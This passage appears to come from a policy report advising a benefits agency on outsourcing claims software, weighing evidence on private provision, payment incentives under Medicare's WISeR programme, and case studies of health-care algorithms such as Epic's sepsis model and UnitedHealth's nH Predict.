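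Other studies of private equity found no harm, or even improvement. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that the 30-day death rate for heart attacks fell by 1.4 percentage points after private equity firms bought hospitals, with no significant change for four other conditions. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions when private equity firms bought primary care practices, and slightly fewer emergency visits. New owners can also change which patients a hospital serves. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) found that hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people on low incomes, fell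 by 12% after private equity firms bought them.

A new owner may bring money for equipment as well as pressure to cut costs. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) followed 125 hospitals that treated heart attacks and had changed owners in Germany, where hospitals can't raise their prices. Heart attack mortality fell by 1.24 percentage points relative to other hospitals, and the acquired hospitals became more likely to have a specialised laboratory for opening blocked arteries. The study shows how a struggling public service might gain from an owner with capital, but it covered mergers and acquisitions in general, so it doesn't show that for-profit owners are better.

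"Commercial supplier" is therefore too broad a category for the benefits agency. The director should also ask who owns the company, how much debt it has, and whether its owners plan to sell it before the contract ends. A profitable company with little debt and long-term owners probably has less reason to cut testing than one that must make large interest payments next year.

### Services where private provision did no worse

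Private provision has sometimes produced better results than public provision, even for vulnerable people. The Healthcare Economist blog describes a 2016 study by Bergman and co-authors of Swedish elderly care between 1990 and 2009, which found that deaths among residents fell when municipalities opened their services to private providers. This finding is hard to reconcile with Hansmann's use of nursing homes as a main example of contract failure. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that the results differ from those of their own ambulance study because elderly people and their families can choose a home, whereas patients don't choose their ambulance.

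They also cite a German study in which for-profit hospitals did at least as well as public ones on common diagnoses, but several others in which for-profit nursing homes did worse than non-profit ones. They couldn't test non-profit ambulances, because no non-profits competed for the Stockholm contracts.

Even US government hospitals don't always perform better than private ones. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Frakes, Gruber and Justicz of military mothers who moved between births and so gave birth in two different hospitals. Private hospitals spent more but had fewer complications. Comparing the same mother's births removes many of the differences between patients, so this result deserves about as much attention as the one on emergencies.

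Health insurers may be a closer parallel to claims software than hospitals are, because insurers help decide which care people can get. Duggan, Vabson and Gruber (2018), in *The Consequences of Health Care Privatization*, studied older Americans who received their Medicare benefits through private plans until those plans left the market. Their use of hospitals then rose sharply, which suggests that the plans had been holding it down. But the researchers found no measurable difference in deaths or in the quality of the hospitals people used. Much of the care that the plans prevented may have been unnecessary, or it may have had benefits that death rates don't measure, such as less pain.

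California required some Medicaid patients to join private managed care plans. *Heterogeneity in the Impact of Privatizing Social Health Insurance* reports that this led to more emergency visits and deaths, with the strongest effects among the sickest patients. The two insurance studies suggest that a private gatekeeper can save money with little harm to people in moderate need while endangering those in great need. An agency that checks only how its average claimant fares could miss that harm.

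### Job counselling and prisons

In welfare, the best evidence is a large French experiment on people at risk of long-term unemployment. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) compared intensive counselling by government caseworkers, who had extra time and resources, with a similar service from private firms. Random assignment decided which programme each person was offered, so the groups should have been alike at the start.

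Among everyone assigned to a programme, whether or not they enrolled, the public and private versions did about equally well. But the private firms enrolled many more people, so the effect on each participant was half as large. For example, suppose each programme is offered to 1,000 people and helps 20 of them find work. If the public programme enrols 200 people and the private one enrols 400, the public programme has helped 10% of its participants and the private one 5%. Which result matters more to the government depends on how much it pays for each enrolment.

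Behaghel and colleagues report that the firms received part of their fee when someone enrolled and the rest on delivery. In a 2012 version of the paper, they found no evidence that the firms picked the people who were easiest to place. They argue that the firms maximised profit by enrolling as many people as possible and making little effort for some of them. In the 2014 version, they add that the firms may not have been very good at counselling. The experiment can't separate the effects of profit, payment terms and inexperience, and a non-profit with the same contract might have behaved the same way.

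According to Knutsson and Tyrefors, the few experiments on outsourcing job placement and vocational rehabilitation point to very small effects, if any. The welfare evidence therefore supports the case against commercial suppliers less strongly than the health evidence does. Outsourcing counselling also risks less harm than outsourcing decisions on claims, because poor counselling leaves someone about where they were, while a wrongful denial takes away income.

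Evidence from justice is harder to interpret. Officials decide which prisoners go to a private prison, often on grounds such as security level and health, so a low rate of reoffending may show only that the prison received easier prisoners. Reoffending rates also don't measure a prison's effect on how long people stay. If guards report more breaches of the rules, a parole board may delay release, and an operator that charges by the day would gain from the delay. A fair comparison would follow similar prisoners from the start of their sentences and count both the days they served and any later crimes. The ambulance and hospital studies can't substitute for this comparison, because keeping someone in custody too long is a different kind of harm from poor medical care.

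### Whether the results carry over to software

Where these studies found harm, staffing was usually the likely cause. Ambulance crews were overworked, nursing home patients got less time with assistants, and emergency departments cut salaries. Claims software processes each additional claim without staff and at almost no cost, so its supplier saves nothing by processing claims badly. The studies' results would apply to such a supplier only if it could cut some other cost without the agency noticing. The obvious candidates are local testing and rechecks of refusals, which the supplier has to repeat for each customer.

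Improving software is also more worthwhile when the improvement can be copied cheaply for many customers. Suppose it costs $500,000 to make the software better at reading handwritten medical letters. An agency that builds its own system bears the whole cost, but a company with 50 customers spends only $10,000 per customer. An ambulance firm has no comparable advantage, because training one crew doesn't improve the others. The Stockholm results may therefore understate what a large supplier can offer. But a foundation or a team that serves many public agencies could spread the cost in the same way as a company.

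Copying software also spreads its faults. An error in claims software affects every similar claim at every agency that uses it until somebody notices, whereas a tired nurse's misjudgments affect only that nurse's patients. So saving a little on testing could do more damage than saving a similar amount on staff.

The supplier can update the software remotely, so it can repair such a fault everywhere within hours. It can also replace the model with a cheaper one after the agency has finished its acceptance tests. An ambulance firm's past results are a reasonable guide to next year's because its staff and habits change more slowly. But by the time researchers publish a software supplier's results, the agency may be using a different version from the one they studied.

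How close the parallel is also depends on who makes the final decision. In Stockholm, the contractor's own nurse decided whether to leave a patient at home, whereas in the benefits agency a public caseworker would normally approve each refusal. Suppose the supplier skimps on tests, and the software recommends 30 more wrongful denials per 1,000 claims as a result. If caseworkers have time to read the files and catch two-thirds of these errors, 10 claimants are harmed. If they have two minutes per claim and catch only a tenth, 27 are harmed, and the supplier's decisions matter almost as much as the ambulance firm's did. Public caseworkers need the time, information and authority to disagree with the software if they are to protect claimants.

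Software is easier for a buyer to compare than ambulance services, because an agency can run the same old claims through two suppliers' systems and see exactly where they disagree. Only one ambulance crew can decide whether to leave a particular patient at home, which is why Knutsson and Tyrefors needed a million call-outs to detect the difference in deaths. The agency would still need experienced staff to investigate the old claims and establish the right answers, including for claims that both systems refused.

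## Reading how the supplier is paid

How a supplier is paid can matter as much as who owns it, as the enrolment fees in the French job-counselling experiment suggest. So the director's second step is to read the payment clause and work out what the company would gain or lose from each extra approval, refusal or hour of checking, and from each refusal that someone later reverses.

### What each form of payment rewards

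Suppose the company bidding for the disability-claims contract would spend $50 to have a person recheck a refusal, and each refusal saves the agency $9,600 a year.

| Payment terms | What one more refusal earns | What a recheck costs the company | How the company could gain at claimants' expense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed fee of $2 million a year | Nothing | $50 | Skip rechecks |
| Reimbursement of costs | Nothing | Nothing | Hardly at all, though it can overcharge the agency |
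| $20 per decision | $20, the same as an approval | $50 | Rush, or refuse claims that will come back |
| 10% of savings | $960 | $50, plus $960 if it reverses the refusal | Refuse eligible people |
| Credit for each office that adopts the system | Nothing | $50 | Sign up offices where the system works badly |

A company paid the same fee for every decision profits more from whichever answer takes less time. If it can refuse a claim over a missing form in one minute, but needs twenty to approve one, refusing is more profitable. If the claimant resubmits and that counts as a new decision, the company also earns a second fee.

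A credit for adoption pays buyers for using a system, whether or not it is accurate. For example, a health ministry might pay clinics a bonus for using an AI tool. Such credits make buyers less likely to drop a bad system, because a clinic that stops using the tool loses its bonus.

These incentives don't depend on who owns the supplier. A foundation with a savings-share contract would also receive $960 per refusal, although its managers couldn't keep the money for themselves. An agency's own team can also face a savings target.

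### How WISeR works

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme is a large current example of savings-share payment. Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or over or have disabilities. Its traditional, government-run version has seldom used prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before a treatment. In 2024, traditional Medicare received about 2 prior authorization requests per 100 patients, while private Medicare Advantage plans received about 170 per 100, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

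In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, extended prior authorization to 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, neck surgery and skin substitutes for wounds. One company reviews the requests in each state. Its software compares the patient's records with Medicare's coverage rules and can approve a request, but only a clinician can deny one. A doctor can treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so the doctor risks not being paid.

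CMS has good reasons to want more checks. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each treatment, which rewards unnecessary ones. Spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). Too little checking can also hurt patients. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

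### What a denial earns

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the payment for a denial that stands:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is roughly what Medicare has recently spent, on average, each time a patient in that state received the service, excluding the patient's share of the bill. The discount accounts for money Medicare would have saved without the company. It equals the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

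With a benchmark of $10,000 and an illustrative discount of 5%, the supplier earns $10,000 × 0.95 × 0.25 = $2,375 for a denial that stands and nothing for an approval. At the worst quality score, the payment for the denial falls to $2,137.50.

Courthouse News put the companies' share at up to 20%. CMS amended the payment terms in December 2025, and the current guide sets the rate at 25%. The participation agreement overrides the guide wherever they conflict, so a director in this position should ask for the signed contract and every amendment.

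Some details of the payment rules matter as much as the percentage. When CMS calculates the payment, it doesn't subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead, even if that care is more expensive. The company also earns nothing when a doctor stops requesting a wasteful treatment, so it profits more from denying a hopeless request than from persuading the doctor not to send one. And if a doctor resubmits a denied request more than 120 days after the first decision, CMS treats it as a new request, so the company can apparently approve the treatment and still keep its payment for the first denial.

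### When denying pays

Suppose a reversed denial costs the company $150 in extra review, and let r be the chance of reversal. On average, denying the $10,000 request earns

(1 − r) × $2,375 − r × $150

This is above zero when r is below 2,375/2,525, or about 94%. So denying pays better than approving unless doctors get more than that share of such denials reversed.

The $150 is an assumption, and the benchmarks are illustrative. The calculation also assumes that the first review costs the same whether it ends in approval or denial, but a denial needs a clinician and an approval may not. The last column of the table adds $100 for the clinician's time.

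| Regional benchmark | Payment for a denial that stands | Reversal rate above which denying loses money | The same, if each denial also needs $100 of clinician time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $2,375 | 94% | 90% |
| $1,000 | $237.50 | 61% | 35% |
| $300 | $71.25 | 32% | Denying always loses money |

The supplier therefore has a strong incentive to deny expensive operations, but little or no incentive to deny cheap injections. Many public complaints about WISeR concern epidural steroid injections, which cost far less than spinal surgery, so the payment for denials is probably not the main cause of those complaints.

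The calculation also leaves out the risk that CMS will punish a company for bad decisions, and any reluctance among the company's clinicians to turn down a patient who needs treatment. It shows a financial incentive to deny requests but is not evidence that any company has acted on it.

### The safeguards

CMS lists its protections in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. An appropriately licensed clinician or clinical reviewer must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits. It loses that payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, and must repay any money already received. CMS also audits decisions and scores the companies on accuracy and speed. It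 can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

The companies must also exempt doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and get 90% of them approved. The companies have some reason to cooperate, because they have to review each request they approve but earn nothing from it.

These constraints are real, but several have gaps. The clinician who reviews a denial works for the company and sees what the software recommends. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. Appeals are also limited in practice, because the doctor must first treat the patient, bill Medicare and wait for it to reject the claim. If the doctor won't risk a rejected claim, the request can only be resubmitted.

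The quality multiplier is too weak to matter much. A company with 1,000 standing denials worth $2,375 each would lose $237,500 if its quality score fell from the best band to the worst. It could make up that loss with about 111 more denials at the lower rate. If the company became less accurate and so denied 12% more requests, it would earn more as long as the denials stood.

Removal from the programme is a much bigger threat, because CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031 and a removed company would lose all its future payments. How well this protects patients depends on whether CMS notices wrongful denials and is willing to act on them.

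### What the companies did

CMS found problems within weeks. EFF sued for the programme's records. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026), Cohen and Guariglia announced the release of more than 800 further pages on 27 October. The pages include warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

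| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases still awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some after 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients, and possibly poor handling of complaints | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
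| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February | No written reply in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed the deadlines for its corrective action plan. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan too because it had missed its turnaround times, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

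Denial rates seem to have differed widely between companies. Two of them together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix denied more requests than it approved. In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, leaving about 16% without approval, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, so a somewhat higher denial rate would be unsurprising.

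Virtix and Cohere work under the same payment formula, so the formula can't fully explain the gap between them. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, although approvals would earn it nothing.

Delays are better documented than wrongful denials. CMS expects a decision within three days, but EFF found a status report listing a request still unanswered after 83 days. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* reports that the company's average turnaround was 8.97 days at its worst and 0.51 days by the eleventh week, which would be in March. Yet on 20 April the University of Washington's hospitals reported waiting 15 to 20 days for a response.

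These figures may measure different waits. CMS's three-day target covers the company's decision, but the doctor also needs a tracking number to schedule the treatment and get paid. One respondent in Ohio reported waiting more than six weeks for a number. The Washington State Medical Association (WSMA, 2026) also told CMS that some practices couldn't get paid despite valid approvals.

A company earns nothing by making a patient wait, but it pays for every review, so hiring people to approve requests faster reduces its profit, much as extra checks do under a fixed fee. A simpler explanation is that CMS launched the programme too soon, about six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that it hadn't fully tested its software, which lacked some functions. CMS, a public body, went ahead anyway, so it shares the blame.

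### What is known about harm to patients

The most detailed account comes from Washington, where the state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell's office published the results in its *Snapshot Report*. Procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to be approved, and almost 100 patients at University of Washington hospitals were waiting for epidural injections. The report also describes a 78-year-old retired mailman whose back pain kept him at home. Virtix denied his injection, then approved it more than seven weeks after the first request. Under the payment rules, Virtix would have earned nothing from that denial, but he still spent those weeks in pain.

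Cantwell opposes the programme, and the hospitals lose time and money to it, so both had a reason to publicise the worst cases. But doctors in other states describe similar problems. An Oklahoma radiologist told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the denial still cited numbness. Some doctors suspect that the AI invents or garbles information. The chief executive of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, said he hadn't heard of any such errors.

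Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that use of the affected services fell immediately. CMS wanted a fall, but wrongful denials would also produce one, so the drop doesn't show whether patients lost care they needed. CMS's letters document late decisions, faulty letters and suspicious patterns, but as Hanson notes, they don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

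CMS could easily publish some of the missing figures. In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives asked it how many denials led to appeals, how many of those appeals succeeded, and what share of denied requests Medicare eventually paid for (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). Researchers could compare these figures with the break-even rates above. The figures would still miss patients whose doctors gave up after the first denial, so an independent reviewer would also need to re-examine a random sample of denials.

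### The GAO decision and the votes in Congress

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (May 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that launched WISeR before the notice took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed, partly because the notice effectively moved decisions on certain claims to companies that gain from reducing Medicare's spending. It added that the practical effect on coverage decisions was still unclear.

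Congress has come close to stopping WISeR. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the programme, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Congress then passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running, and the programme was still operating at the start of December 2026. The law expires on 11 December, and Hanson notes that opponents could use the next spending bill to halt WISeR. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

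### Reviewers paid for their costs

Medicare already had private companies reviewing claims under different terms. Its regional contractors are health insurers that process claims and, for a few services, handle prior authorization. CMS reimburses them for the cost of their reviews, so they earn no more from a denial than from an approval. CMS could therefore have removed the reward for denials without bringing the work in-house.

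The main weakness of this arrangement is that a contractor gains little from becoming more efficient. GAO notes that people review fewer than 1% of Medicare claims. Paying a company a share of the savings gives it a reason to invest in better software and makes it bear the risk that the software doesn't save money.

However, the evidence CMS cites for prior authorization in traditional Medicare comes from the older arrangement. After CMS introduced it for certain outpatient procedures, half-yearly spending on five of them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. When CMS required it for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. These results suggest that prior authorization can save money safely, but they can't show whether it stays safe when reviewers earn a share of the savings.

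Researchers won't be able to answer that question cleanly from WISeR either. It introduced new reviewers, AI tools and savings-share payment at the same time, for services that mostly hadn't needed approval before. If patients do badly, researchers will struggle to tell which change was responsible. CMS could have tested the payment terms by giving reviewers in three of the states the same software but paying them for their costs instead of a share of the savings.

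Medicare also pays reviewers called Recovery Auditors a share of the overpayments they recover. Their incentive resembles the WISeR companies', but they examine claims only after Medicare has paid. By then the patient has had the treatment, so a mistaken decision mainly costs the doctor or hospital money. A benefits agency couldn't copy this arrangement safely, because a claimant who has to repay money has usually already spent it on rent and food.

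## Comparing suppliers' records in health care

The director can work out from the payment terms what a supplier stands to gain from carelessness, but not whether it has been careless. The third step is to look at how existing systems have performed. Health care is a good place to start, because hospitals record what happens to patients and researchers can check software's predictions against those records. It matters who tested each system as well as who built it. A bad result for a company's tool counts against commercial suppliers only if someone has tested other builders' tools as thoroughly, and if profit explains the fault better than an ordinary mistake would.

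### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest US seller of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic had built and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

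Epic put the accuracy of its sepsis prediction model at 76% to 83%, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 50%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 63%. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed 67% of the patients who had it.

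Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers says that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to be clinically useful. The model's predictions also seem to have reflected doctors' suspicions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that in a later Michigan study, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using predictions from the whole stay, but 62% using only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

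Profit doesn't explain these mistakes especially well. A company might choose billing codes to save money, since every hospital already has them, but a university team on a small grant might do the same. Epic's commercial interests probably had more influence on how it sold the model. Ethics Unwrapped notes that Epic treated the model as a trade secret, so independent researchers couldn't test it until some had access to the records of a hospital that used it. Epic also paid health systems credits of up to $1 million for using its algorithms, according to an investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

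Epic replied that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one customer, Prisma Health, and by 7% at another, Yale. Those results are some evidence in Epic's favour, but deaths can also fall because a hospital trains its staff or changes its treatment rules at the same time.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, the year after the critical study. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The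 company had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the results supported Epic's figures.

The results still varied a lot between hospitals. For each health system, the researchers found the score at which the new version would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
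| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column covers patients who became septic within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on these patients' scores. If these cases are counted as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases.

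False alarms also remain common. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the effect on deaths, so it's still unclear whether the better model saves lives.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the old model had by then produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The old model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Some hospitals that kept it may have found that it works for their patients, but others have probably never checked.

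### Optum's risk score

Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, sold a score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with the health of about 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among the patients whom the hospital automatically considered for help, correcting this would have raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%.

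The fault arose because Optum had trained the score to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. So people who had gone without care got lower scores, as if they were healthier.

This is hard to blame on profit. Insurers and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, so a prediction of cost was close to what they wanted to buy. Obermeyer and colleagues note that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools. Optum also worked with the researchers after they reported the problem, and a version that predicted a mix of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. Since the fix mainly involved changing what the tool predicted, Optum can't have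 saved much by leaving the fault. It might have saved something by not checking whether errors differed between groups, but its customers could have checked too.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case for blaming profit is stronger for nH Predict, a tool from another UnitedHealth company, naviHealth. Older patients often spend time in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. nH Predict compares each patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they'll need. UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans receive a set payment for each member, so they keep what they don't spend on care. An estimate that is too low can save the insurer money, much as a denial earns money for a WISeR company.

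Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle at the age of 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for almost a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), which also explains the claim that the tool has a "90% error rate". According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 could include thousands of mistakes or very few, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

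Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites STAT's report that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the tool's estimates, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Staff could give patients who recovered slowly more time only if other patients left early.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it, and must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians. Even if all of this is true, the tool could still cause wrongful denials. A coordinator with a target to meet might refer a case as soon as the estimated days ran out, so the estimate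 would influence which patients faced a possible denial.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) supports the plaintiffs' suspicions. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The three largest Medicare Advantage insurers all denied this kind of care far more often than other kinds, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024). But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the increase alone doesn't show how much the software contributed.

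No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced doctors' judgment. The surviving claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on the savings it expected from naviHealth, how it rewarded coordinators, and its internal review of the tool (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). These could provide unusually direct evidence about motive. The company doesn't have to hand over the source code, data or rules, so the case may never establish how accurate the estimates are.

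The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the reviews they were promised (Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)). On 1 September, a judge allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that courts can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator (the court's *Minute Entry* (2026)). The court had not certified the case as a class action when the company filed its new answer three days later. In May, the court had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)), but the September ruling may delay those dates. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

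### Tools built by health services

Kaiser Permanente, whose health plan and hospitals are non-profit, built Advance Alert Monitor, a tool that aims to give staff about 12 hours' warning when patients on ordinary wards are likely to deteriorate. Alerts go to nurses working remotely, who read the patient's record and, if worried, call a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. Ward staff therefore don't have to sort through the false alarms themselves.

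Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019, so its researchers could compare hospitals that had it with hospitals still waiting for it. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared 15,487 stays in which the system raised an alert with 28,462 in which it would have raised one if it had been running. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system.

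This is better evidence than Epic has for either version of its sepsis model, because it measures deaths and has a comparison group. But Kaiser didn't assign patients at random, and its own researchers did the evaluation. The result also depends on the nurses' work, so a hospital that bought the same model without hiring the nurses might see little benefit. Kaiser also had a financial motive. Because it insures the patients it treats, it saves money when they stay out of intensive care. A for-profit company that both insured and treated patients would have the same incentive.

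The VA, the US veterans' department, has a more mixed record. Each month, its REACH VET programme identifies the patients at each site with the highest predicted risk of suicide, so that clinicians can contact them and review their care. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment Suicide Risk Modeling Clinical Program* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) found that patients in the programme attended more appointments and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but it found no reduction in deaths. In 2024 the Fuller Project, a news organisation that covers women's issues, reported that the model favoured white men and ignored sexual trauma during military service, which is much more common among women. A public body with no profit motive had therefore also built a tool with a serious omission.

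### A commercial tool in a public trial

A commercial tool did well in the most rigorous of these tests. In Sweden's public breast-screening programme, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual check by two radiologists or to a check supported by Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The software scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores.

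Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Harm from a careless cut in staff time would show up as more cancers discovered by women between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, although the difference could be due to chance.

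ScreenPoint had as much reason to exaggerate its product's accuracy as Epic did. But the researchers chose the comparison and the outcomes in advance, and followed the women long enough to find cancers that screening had missed. A benefits agency could run a similar trial by randomly assigning claims to caseworkers with and without the software, and having experienced staff recheck a sample of the refusals in each group.

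### Whether the builder or the test matters more

Most hospitals rely on tests done by others or run much simpler ones themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% had models from their electronic records supplier. Only 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias.

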